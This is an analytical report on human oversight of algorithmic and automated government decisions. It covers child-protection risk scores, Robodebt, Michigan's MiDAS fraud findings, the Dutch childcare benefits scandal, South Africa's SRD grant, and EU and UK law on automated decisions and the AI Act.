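The agency must also decide whether to show investigators the score. Seeing it would help them understand why they were visiting a family, but it could also influence what they find. The agency would then lose the kind of independent check on the score that De-Arteaga and colleagues used.

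There is little evidence that staff decide better if they judge a case before seeing the score. Judging first made no detectable difference to accuracy in the skin-diagnosis experiments, and in Douglas County, teams that saw the score last mostly defended the decision they had already made. An agency could instead show a summary of the family's history at the start and the score only after staff have recorded a first judgement. This might save effort without anchoring staff to the score, but nobody seems to have tested it in casework.

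A team may be preferable to one worker. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that senior hotline workers were far more likely than junior ones to order an investigation at the same score. If one person decides, the outcome for a family may depend on who handles the report. A team of senior and junior workers could reduce that variation.

But no trial has compared the two arrangements using the same score, and they may differ less in practice than they do officially. Allegheny assigns one screener and one supervisor to each report, but Kawakami and colleagues found that staff in its open office often discussed puzzling scores with one another.

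### Defaults and written reasons

If staff are free to ignore a score, it may have little effect. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a county in the western United States where, for technical reasons, only teams that met in the morning could see a score. They estimate that the score slightly reduced investigations of lower-risk reports, but that this effect faded over time even though staff seemed to consult the score more often. They suggest that agencies consider investigating high-scoring reports by default and requiring a written reason for any override.

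The study is weak evidence for that proposal. Because timestamps were unreliable, the researchers could not tell morning from afternoon meetings held before the tool was introduced, so they could not check whether the two already differed. After the tool was introduced, morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average scores were similar. It is therefore hard to conclude that the score reduced investigations. Vaithianathan also helped build Allegheny's tool.

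Defaults seem to change decisions, since the tool's lasting effect on Allegheny's racial gap was in cases whose scores carried the mandatory label. But in the trial by Grimon and Mills, children came to less harm when staff had a tool with no default, so an agency may not need one. Defaults also have a drawback if staff follow them against their better judgement, as some in Allegheny said they did. Nobody has established whether the staff or the score was right in those cases.

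A coloured label might act as a default even if the agency does not intend it to. In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, teams ordered more investigations when a score just crossed into the red "very high" band. But most other changes of colour had no detectable effect, and moving from "very low" to "low" seemed to reduce investigations. Some of these results may therefore be due to chance.

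Requiring staff to write a reason for each override makes it possible to review their decisions, but also makes agreeing with the software the easier option. Evidence from Allegheny and Poland suggests the requirement can discourage overrides, whether or not they are right. Neither study shows how many overrides staff would have made without the requirement, or whether writing reasons improved the ones they did make.

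It would probably help to keep the note short and ask for the fact that the score missed, such as "father in jail, no contact with child". Reviewers could then check the fact and see which kinds of reason are usually right. An agency could also ask for reasons in a random sample of cases where staff agreed with a high score. Staff could then no longer avoid all paperwork by agreeing, and the agency would learn whether they had examined those cases.

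### Telling staff how cases turned out

Allegheny's staff were regularly told how often they had disagreed with the score, but they rarely learned whether they had been right. Such feedback can teach people to agree more often without helping them tell good advice from bad. Kawakami and colleagues recommend telling staff how cases turned out and what staff and the tool each contributed. They also recommend involving staff in choosing how to measure a good decision.

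There is no direct evidence that outcome feedback would improve casework. The pooled laboratory experiments weakly suggest that it helps people work with AI, but none of them assigned it at random. In child protection, the feedback would also be one-sided, because staff seldom hear about children whose reports they closed. If they learn only about unnecessary visits, they could become too reluctant to investigate.

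An agency could reduce this problem by investigating a small random sample of the reports it would normally close. The sample would also show how often closing a report was a mistake, which the agency can't learn from its ordinary records. But the agency would be investigating some families only to gather information, which the law may not allow. Where the law forbids this, staff could at least learn about later referrals and injuries among children whose reports they had closed.

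## Inquiries into automated benefit decisions

In Allegheny County and Colorado, staff considered every scored report before the agency acted on it. In the 2010s, benefit agencies in Australia and Michigan let software conclude that people owed money or had committed fraud, often without any staff member looking at the case. Both governments later had to investigate and pay people back. Investigators can obtain internal documents that researchers rarely see, so they can show what officials knew and what staff could have done.

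### Robodebt and the averaging error

In 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services began a scheme to recover overpaid benefits, popularly known as "Robodebt". The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, heard 115 witnesses and received more than 958,000 documents. The commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), shows how one faulty calculation produced debts for people who owed nothing.

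Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, which the person reports at the time. Employers told the tax office only the total they had paid the person over a longer period, often a whole year. Robodebt's software compared the two records. If they differed and the person didn't explain why, the software divided the employer's figure equally among the fortnights in that period.

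Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and lives on benefit for the other 13.

| | Actual earnings per fortnight | Averaged earnings per fortnight |
|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work, no benefit | A$1,000 | A$500 |
| 13 fortnights on benefit | A$0 | A$500 |
| Total for the year | A$13,000 | A$13,000 |

The person correctly reported no earnings while on benefit but now appears to have hidden A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified rule), the software calculates an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in all. The scheme's 10% penalty brings the false debt to A$2,860.

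Averaging is reliable only if the person worked for exactly the period the employer reported and earned the same amount every fortnight. According to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, averaging works especially badly for students because the academic year doesn't match the tax year.

### From 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week

The department had compared tax and benefit records for years, but treated a mismatch only as a reason to look at the file. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. An officer read the file and contacted the person, and if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for details of each payment.

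Robodebt removed these steps in most cases. The department sent the person a letter, and the person had to go online to disprove the employer's figure for periods up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Some people had moved and never received a letter. Others confirmed the annual total because it was correct, without any warning that the software would then average it.

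In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could expect to apply averaging to most of the rest. It still began sending 20,000 notices a week in September 2016. By late January 2017, it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

The debt notices didn't explain the calculation. A simple table of the income the software had assigned to each fortnight would have let many people spot the error, since they knew when they had been out of work. Fok and Weld recommend explanations that people can check in this way.

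Some people appealed to a tribunal, which set aside a number of debts because an average can't prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The department corrected those debts but kept using averaging for everyone else, so human review fixed individual mistakes without changing the rule that caused them. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other affected people were unlikely to learn of them. The government stopped raising debts on averages alone only in November 2019, when it was about to settle a court case it expected to lose.

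The Australian government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people over its Robodebt scheme and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. A first compensation settlement paid out about A$112 million in 2022. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved another A$475 million on 23 June 2026. Lawyers expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, while people who chose an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028. SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* reports about 125,000 registered claimants, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each, and a total cost to the government of more than A$2.4 billion for the scheme. The government had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

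### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without staff

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud by looking for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported. Northern Express (2025) describes a claimant named Martin who was paid every two weeks for a part-time job. The agency wanted weekly figures, so Martin divided each payment by two. For example, Martin would have reported earnings of $100 one week and $300 the next as $200 for each. The employer reported the real weekly amounts, and MiDAS issued a fraud finding against Martin without human review. It took Martin a year and a half to overturn the finding.

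A fraud finding was far more serious than an ordinary overpayment, because state law set penalties of 400% of the overpayment, the Associated Press (2017) reported. Someone overpaid by $1,000 would owe another $4,000 in penalties.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

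| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Many accounts, including one by the University of Michigan (2024), instead give an error rate of 93%. That figure comes from an earlier stage of the review, which covered only about 22,000 of the computer's findings.

Some people whose cases were reversed still owed money. According to the agency, in most of the reversed cases people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The computer could detect that two numbers differed, but it could not determine from that alone whether someone had lied or made a mistake.

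The error rate in the table is half as high for cases referred to investigators, but the investigators may not have caused the difference. The agency didn't choose at random which cases to refer, and those it referred may have had stronger evidence of fraud from the start. The amount of human involvement is also unclear, since the agency describes these cases only as having "some level of staff involvement".

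Partway through its review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it had reviewed 14,454 of the cases involving staff and reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5%. To explain the errors, it said that in 72% of the reversals it had averaged a person's wages over a three-month quarter.

This was almost the same mistake as Robodebt's. Suppose someone earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses the job and claims benefit for the remaining seven weeks of the quarter. Averaged over the whole quarter, the earnings come to $462 a week, so the person seems to have worked while claiming. An investigator who accepted that figure would confirm the finding, however carefully they read the rest of the file.

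Without the reversals caused by averaging, the reversal rate at that stage would have been about 13%. Some of the averaging-based findings that were reversed may have been correct, because the agency reversed them whenever an employer failed to provide weekly figures, but the agency had no good evidence for them. In another 15% of reversals, the agency got new information by contacting the claimant, which an investigator could perhaps have done before accusing anyone of fraud.

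Michigan has since passed a law that forbids the agency to find fraud without human verification. This would have stopped the computer from deciding alone, but it would not have prevented the wrong decisions in the 44% of investigator cases that the agency later reversed. To avoid those, investigators needed weekly wage records and a reason to doubt the average.

### Dutch officials who could see the file but not the reasons

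In the Netherlands, officials were involved throughout, and tens of thousands of parents still suffered serious harm. The Dutch tax authority pays parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for risk, and officials checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International (2021), in *Xenophobic Machines*, reports that one of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The officials received no information about why an application had scored highly.

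An official could therefore examine a parent's paperwork but not the grounds for suspicion. If the screen had listed "not a Dutch citizen" as a reason, some officials might have objected, as Chan's lenders did when explanations revealed discrimination, while others might have agreed with it. Without a reason, they knew only that the family had a high risk score. A thorough search of almost anyone's childcare records may turn up a missing receipt or signature. Finding one would seem to confirm the score, although a search of low-scoring families' records might have found just as many.

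The consequences depended mainly on the recovery rule. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves and prove it. Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, of which the benefit covers €10,000 and the parent must pay €2,000. If the parent can prove paying only €1,500, a proportionate rule would reclaim about €417. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the tax authority reclaimed the whole €10,000, so an official who correctly identified a €500 shortfall could still ruin the family by following the rule.

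The Netherlands' highest administrative court upheld this reading of the law for years before abandoning it in October 2019. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and criticised parliament and the courts as well as the government. The government resigned in January 2021.

Some of the harm came from decisions that people made without a risk model, about a group they had chosen themselves. In a 2017 report, the Dutch National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority's harsh treatment of 232 families. Investigators were suspicious of a childminding agency and had stopped the benefits of parents who used it, without first establishing that each family had done anything wrong. Human involvement offers little protection if the people involved share the suspicion or have to apply a disproportionate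 rule.

### South Africa's grant and the pending appeal

South Africa's dispute is about people who never received a grant, whereas the three scandals mostly concerned money that governments tried to take back. The Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced in 2020, pays people with little or no income R370 (about US$23) a month. According to Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, new regulations in April 2022 made applications online-only. Software checked applicants' bank accounts and government databases, and in many cases the result was final. People could appeal only online.

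One check treated bank deposits as evidence of income, although a deposit might be a loan or money received for someone else. The Daily Maverick (2026) reported that the Department of Social Development defended the bank check as "one of the most effective and accurate mechanisms" available. The check may well measure accurately how much money entered an account, but software that has only the deposit record can't determine how much of that money the applicant earned.

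On 23 January 2025, the Gauteng High Court (2025) ruled for the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, the groups that had challenged the regulations. According to the Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026), the court found the online-only system and the automated checks unlawful. It ordered the government to accept applications in person, and to raise the grant and the income limit over time.

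The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports the two groups' claims that the databases wrongly excluded people 33% of the time and that the government rejected 99% of appeals. If both figures are right and apply to similar people, the appeals can't have been an effective check. An independent review of 100 exclusions, 33 of them wrong, should overturn about 33 rather than one. But both figures come from one side of the lawsuit, and people who appeal may differ from excluded people who don't.

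In *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*, Damons (2026) reports that the judges asked whether it was fair to require people who can't afford a phone to apply online for the SRD grant. The National Treasury argued that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. The court had still not ruled by 25 November, and the government was holding back a planned policy on permanent income support until it did (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

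Gaffley writes that the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022 and blames the digital process. However, the same regulations also cut the monthly income limit from R595 to R350, according to allAfrica's *Government ordered to "progressively increase" the grant and income threshold*. A careful caseworker would also have refused the grant to someone who earned R450 in wages, but someone who received R450 as a loan would have lost it only because nobody asked what the money was. The fall includes both groups, and the total doesn't show how many people were in each.

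### Separating automation from the rules it applied

Australia came close to testing what would happen if people applied the same rule as the software. In 2015, before the online system existed, the department ran a manual version of Robodebt in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the employer's figure if the person didn't respond. The averaging error therefore did not depend on software, and Michigan's investigators also made a version of it.

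But people couldn't have applied the rule to nearly as many cases. The department planned to examine 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. That would have taken 43 years at the old rate of 20,000 reviews a year, but would take ten months with letters going out at 20,000 a week.

The harm from wrong debts depends on three things that multiply:

total wrongly claimed = number of cases × share that are wrong × average size of a wrong debt.

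Suppose an agency reviews 20,000 cases a year, gets 10% wrong and claims A$2,000 too much in each of those. Its wrongful claims total A$4 million a year. If software raises the number of cases to a million with the same error rate, the total is A$200 million. If the error rate also rises to 50% because nobody calls the person or the employer, the total is A$1 billion. No percentage of that A$1 billion can be attributed to automation, because either a better rule or a smaller programme would have prevented most of it.

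Automation mainly increased the number of cases. It also raised the error rate where it replaced a conversation that would have revealed the mistake. Law and policy determined what counted as proof and how much a mistake cost the person. The Dutch recovery rule could turn a €417 debt into €10,000, and Michigan's penalties could multiply a debt by five, whether a person or a computer had made the decision.

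Budgets influenced all of these cases. An agency that saves money when its software errs against claimants has little financial reason to look for those errors. The Australian department's projected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The Royal Commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, but the proposal to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and said that no new legislation was necessary. In Michigan, a fund that collected penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). South Africa cut the grant's budget by billions of rands as the number of recipients fell.

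In all four systems, a mismatch, a missing document or an unexplained deposit also counted against the person, who then had to prove the agency wrong. Many of these people were poor, and some had no internet access or no records from years before. The agency could often have obtained the missing fact more easily, for instance by asking an employer for weekly wages. When it left that to claimants, it could not tell whether those who failed to respond had a defence.

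The Royal Commission recommended a clear way for people to have automated decisions reviewed, explanations in plain language, publication of the rules and algorithms, and a body to audit such systems. Publishing the rules might have helped most in Australia, because anyone who understood casual work could have spotted the averaging error without seeing individual cases. Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* argues that reforms of this kind protect individuals better but do little about the more powerful structural causes. The Australian record supports that concern, since the department continued for years after lawyers and tribunal members identified the fault.

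### Failures attract inquiries

Governments hold inquiries after something has gone badly wrong, so the cases they examine are a poor guide to how often automation fails. Suppose 100 agencies automate their benefit decisions, ten cause a scandal, and inquiries find that all ten had removed staff review. If 45 of the other 90 had also removed it, then ten of the 55 agencies without staff review failed, compared with none of the 45 that kept it, and staff review looks valuable. If all 90 had removed it, its absence doesn't explain why those ten failed and the others didn't. An inquiry into only the ten can't distinguish these possibilities.

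Inquiries seldom examine automation that worked, and the trials in which machines decided some cases well were in fact-checking and medicine, not benefits. Inquiries also rarely measure how accurate staff were before the software was introduced. Michigan came closest by reviewing both kinds of finding, but it had no sample of decisions that investigators had made without seeing the computer's flag.

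Inquiries can establish how a particular failure happened and who knew about it. The Royal Commission into Robodebt showed that warnings had reached officials before the scheme began, which no experiment or set of case records would have revealed. To learn how often automated decisions are wrong, an agency would have to check a random sample of them against reliable evidence, whether or not anyone had complained. Australia's department expanded Robodebt in 2016 without properly evaluating its pilot. Even if only one in ten debts calculated by averaging income had been wrong, comparing 100 of them with people's payslips would almost certainly have revealed at least one error before the department sent the first 20,000 letters.

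## Legal argument: what a human decision-maker is for

Suppose a benefits agency checked its software against payslips and found that the software made fewer mistakes than the staff. Many people would still want a person to decide their claim, partly for reasons other than accuracy.

One reason to have a human decision-maker is accountability, because a manager or a judge can ask an official who refuses a claim to justify the refusal. Under UK law, the person or body that holds a power must also normally exercise it themselves. Solicitors Journal's *AI and public law* warns that if a computer appears to have taken the decision, a court might regard this as unlawful delegation.

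Claimants may also want a hearing. Someone whose bank deposits came from a loan rather than income needs to explain that to a person who can change the result. Claimants also need reasons, because it is hard to contest a refusal without knowing what led to it.

Lastly, a person can make an exception. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, points out that judges, teachers and social workers apply policies whose goals are often vague or conflicting, so they need discretion to fit a decision to the case. Virginia's judges used this discretion when they were lenient with young defendants who had high risk scores.

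Few of these reasons require a person to decide every case. The head of an agency can answer for its software. A hearing can come after an automated decision if the person affected can wait for it without serious harm. Software can give reasons, provided they reflect how it reached the decision. The need for exceptions is the best argument for a human decision-maker, but it applies only where the usual rule fits badly, and someone has to identify those cases first.

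### When a human decision does more harm

People are inconsistent and prejudiced too. Senior hotline workers ordered investigations far more often than junior ones for cases with the same risk score. People may also fail to stop an AI from discriminating. HR and banking professionals followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one. Green accepts that discretion can lead to biased or arbitrary treatment, and cites evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants.

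A slow or mistaken human decision also harms the person it concerns. Suppose an office receives 10,000 benefit claims. Its software would take a day to decide each claim and get 4% wrong, while staff would take six weeks and get 6% wrong. Having staff decide every claim would produce 200 more wrong decisions. A claimant who can't pay the rent during those six weeks gains little from knowing that a person will read the file.

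The office could instead let the software approve claims but not refuse them. If it approved 7,000, only the other 3,000 claimants would have to wait, and they are the ones who might need a hearing. Wrong approvals would cost the public money, or cost the claimants if the agency later demanded repayment. This compromise doesn't work for bail or child protection, where either decision can do serious harm.

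### Credit scores and the right to an explanation in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

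The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered what counts as such a decision in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

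The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Without this ruling, people in the woman's position would have had nobody to ask how their score was calculated, because the credit agency could reply that it hadn't made the decision and the lender generally wouldn't know.

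A bank employee's signature therefore doesn't necessarily take a decision outside Article 22. But the court in SCHUFA didn't say how strongly a score must influence the decision. Polish job-centre staff almost never changed a computed profile, which looks like strong reliance. Reliance looks weaker in Colorado, where child-protection teams investigated no more high-scoring families when they could see the score. The court was also responding to a gap in legal protection that arises when one organisation calculates a score and another uses it, so a court might treat an agency that does both differently.

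In 2025, the CJEU ruled on what people can find out about automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good.

The court decided that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain, briefly and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must show it to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

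Explaining what would have changed the answer made no measurable difference to decision-makers' accuracy in Haag's pooled experiments. But the explanation in the Austrian case is for the customer, who can use it to contest the decision. A customer who learns that a missed payment lowered the score can object that the payment was somebody else's, which a bank employee looking at the same screen might have no way of knowing. Experiments on whether explanations help decision-makers are therefore weak evidence on whether applicants should have them.

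### The UK's safeguards and the official who signs

The UK has since relaxed its version of Article 22. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. The new rules apply to decisions made from 5 February 2026. Under Article 22C of the UK GDPR, people subject to a significant automated decision must receive information about it and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.

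These safeguards apply only if a decision is "based solely on automated processing", which the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines as having "no meaningful human involvement". The government can specify in regulations what counts as meaningful. The data protection regulator began consulting on new guidance in March 2026.

Suppose the same software recommends refusing two people a housing grant. It sends the first refusal automatically, and that applicant has all the Article 22C rights. In the second case, an official reads the file for five minutes, agrees with the recommendation and signs the refusal. If that review counts as meaningful involvement, the second applicant has none of those rights, even if the recommendation determined the outcome.

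The second applicant may still have an ordinary appeal or a right to reasons, and an official has at least looked at the file. But *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) notes that automation bias matters most in government when an official works alongside an automated process. The special safeguards therefore stop applying where automation bias is most likely to be a problem.

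Older principles of public law may help. Zerilli et al., in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, note that UK law forbids officials to "fetter" their discretion, for instance by following departmental policy without thinking about the case. Uncritical reliance on an algorithm could be a similar fault, though it would be hard to prove from an official's signature alone.

### Tameside and the duty to inquire

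In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) proposes another way to challenge such decisions, based on a 1970s dispute about schools in Tameside, in northern England. A newly elected council wanted to keep its selective grammar schools instead of carrying out an approved plan to replace them. It had little time to select pupils for the coming year, and teachers had threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary judged the council's choice unreasonable and ordered it to follow the plan.

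Lord Diplock, one of the judges, asked whether the education secretary had considered the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers' help, and so had too little information to judge the council unreasonable.

Huq argues that an official who relies on AI has the same duty to inquire. If AI materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry should cover the system's reliability and suitability as well as the facts of the case. The more the official relies on the AI, the more the inquiry should cover. For the housing grant, this might mean finding out whether anyone has tested the software on applicants with irregular earnings.

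This approach avoids part of what Bainbridge called an impossible task, because officials would not have to outperform the software case by case. Their agency would instead need evidence that relying on it was sensible. A successful challenge could also lead the agency to test the system for everyone, whereas Australian tribunals corrected individual debts while Robodebt kept running. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* likewise considers whether the Tameside duty could require public bodies to collect information about how they affect people in general.

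However, judges mostly let the authority decide how much to inquire. They intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The legal scholar Paul Craig, whom Huq discusses, doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it is, because when an official relies heavily on an AI system, information about the system's reliability becomes central to a rational decision.

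Huq's argument is persuasive if an agency has done no testing, but weaker if the agency has a supplier's report showing that the software is 90% accurate. A judge might accept the report as a reasonable inquiry, although it doesn't show whether officials using the software make good decisions. Applicants must also know that AI was used before they can challenge its use. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights (2026) found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them.

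### The AI Act's duties on oversight

The EU's AI Act covers part of this gap, because its rules on human oversight also apply to systems that only advise. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

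These duties don't yet apply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, a postponement in 2026 moved their start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, including credit scoring and public services, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

| Rule | Applies from | Which decisions or systems | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | 2018 | Significant decisions by automated processing alone, including some scores | No such decisions without a contract, legal authority or consent, plus safeguards |
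| UK GDPR, Article 22C | 5 February 2026 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information, representations, human intervention and a way to contest |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | December 2027 or August 2028 | High-risk AI, including AI that advises | A design that people can oversee, override and stop |

The AI Act also has an exception for some systems that assist people. A provider can assess its own system as not high-risk if, for example, the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Article 14 then does not apply. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that people may rely too much on such a system whatever its provider intended.

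### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green objects that such laws depend on an ability people have not shown. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies about human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defined "meaningful" precisely, but they generally expected overseers to be free to disagree with the algorithm, to understand it and to consider all the relevant information.

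According to Green, letting people override algorithms does not help much, because they usually do so in the wrong cases. Explanations do not reliably help people spot errors and may increase their trust in bad advice. Automation bias persists even when people are trained and explicitly told to check.

Some guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that a decision is effectively automated. This could encourage staff to override the algorithm more often, with or without good reason. If an algorithm is right 95% of the time, an official who rejects one recommendation in ten to look independent must reject some correct recommendations, because only one in 20 is wrong.

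Green's second objection is that oversight can make a bad system seem acceptable and shift the blame to junior staff. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators made mistakes, but the chief and the suppliers were responsible for introducing such an inaccurate tool.

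The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on oversight in a similar way in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that courts have no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence, and that if a score may change one, judges' discretion doesn't remove the concern about its quality.

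Research since Green's article is more mixed on how well people oversee algorithms. Most judges in one American city overrode an algorithm badly, but the endoscopists' overrides on colorectal lesions were mostly right, and Colorado's child-protection teams seem to have made good use of a risk score. Green argues that if an algorithm leaves out something essential, the agency should add it or stop using the algorithm. The Colorado score left out the new allegation, but the teams apparently did well at taking it into account themselves.

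These exceptions weaken Green's claim that oversight rarely works, but they also give agencies more reason to test oversight, because an agency can't know in advance whether its staff will resemble the endoscopists or the judges.

### Making agencies justify the system first

Green would therefore require the agency to justify using an algorithm in important decisions before it does so. The agency would first have to show that the use does not violate basic rights. The algorithm's role would then depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs.

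| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm if research shows a benefit | People alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm if research shows a benefit |

If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency would test the combination, first with lay people and then with staff like its own. It would publish the results and get approval from the public or an elected body. After adoption, it would keep monitoring how staff used the tool. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology, in which the city council must approve each use.

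This would direct attention to the managers who choose a system, and it would have made it much harder to launch Robodebt without a proper evaluation. It also serves accountability better than a signature from a junior official who had no say. But elected bodies can make mistakes too. The Dutch inquiry into childcare benefits criticised parliament as well as the government.

A laboratory study could not have shown whether the Colorado score would prevent injuries to children, so Green's rules might need to allow limited randomised trials before full approval.

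Green's default is that people decide alone until research shows that an algorithm helps, which puts the burden of proof entirely on those who want to use one. If staff are already making many serious mistakes, a long approval process harms the people whom a good tool would have helped. An agency could reduce this problem by also measuring its staff's unaided decisions when it tests the tool. Elected representatives could then compare the risks of adopting the tool with those of doing without it.

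### Awareness of automation bias

Article 14 recognises the problem Green describes. It requires that overseers be able "to remain aware" of a possible tendency to over-rely on AI. But knowing about a bias may not prevent it. A provider could put a warning on the screen, claim to have met this duty and leave staff making the same errors.

Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will try to meet the duty with a simple notice. They argue that this would misread Article 14, which requires effective oversight and therefore measures that make over-reliance less likely. Even on this stricter reading, the provider controls only some of the causes of over-reliance. It designs the screen, but the organisation using the system decides how many cases staff must handle and whether managers discourage overrides. Polish counsellors, for example, had no more than five minutes per interview,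 and a better screen would not have changed that.

The AI Act separately requires the organisation using a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this should include helping staff to recognise automation bias, although the requirement does not mention this. In the UK, the Joint Committee on Human Rights is concerned that powerful AI developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems.

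Article 14 also mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance, the rejection of correct recommendations. In the invented hotline figures, screeners followed 760 of 850 correct recommendations and 110 of 150 wrong ones, and made 800 correct decisions. Suppose a warning leads them to reject one in ten of the recommendations they would otherwise have followed, whether correct or wrong. They would then follow 684 correct recommendations and 99 wrong ones. Over-reliance would fall by 11 cases, but correct decisions would fall from 800 to 735.

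Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the law may reflect a deliberate preference for human errors over decisions that people leave to machines. This position is coherent, but the harm would fall on the people whose cases the staff decide wrongly.

The duty will be hard to enforce. *Automation bias* is a pattern across decisions, so it can rarely be detected from just one, and there may be no agreed correct answer to compare decisions with. Suppose an AI selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's fairness standard of 80%, but selecting one more woman would make the rates equal, so an overseer might reasonably see no discrimination. Experts could look for other signs of automation bias, such as timestamps showing that staff approved each case within seconds. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements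 in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes setting clear standards for effective oversight as an unsolved challenge.

Green's tests would provide better evidence because they would measure, before the system is put into use, how often staff follow good and bad advice. Laux and Ruschemeier agree that testing each arrangement might be the "gold standard", but expect little willingness to impose the cost on every high-risk system. As a cheaper option, they propose that the technical standards under the AI Act refer to the latest research on how people work with AI.

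### Oversight as a relationship between people

*Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) argues that the AI Act and much of the research focus too narrowly on one person and one machine. Professionals develop their judgement by working with others, so the quality of oversight depends on their relationships with colleagues, the system's developers and the people their decisions affect.

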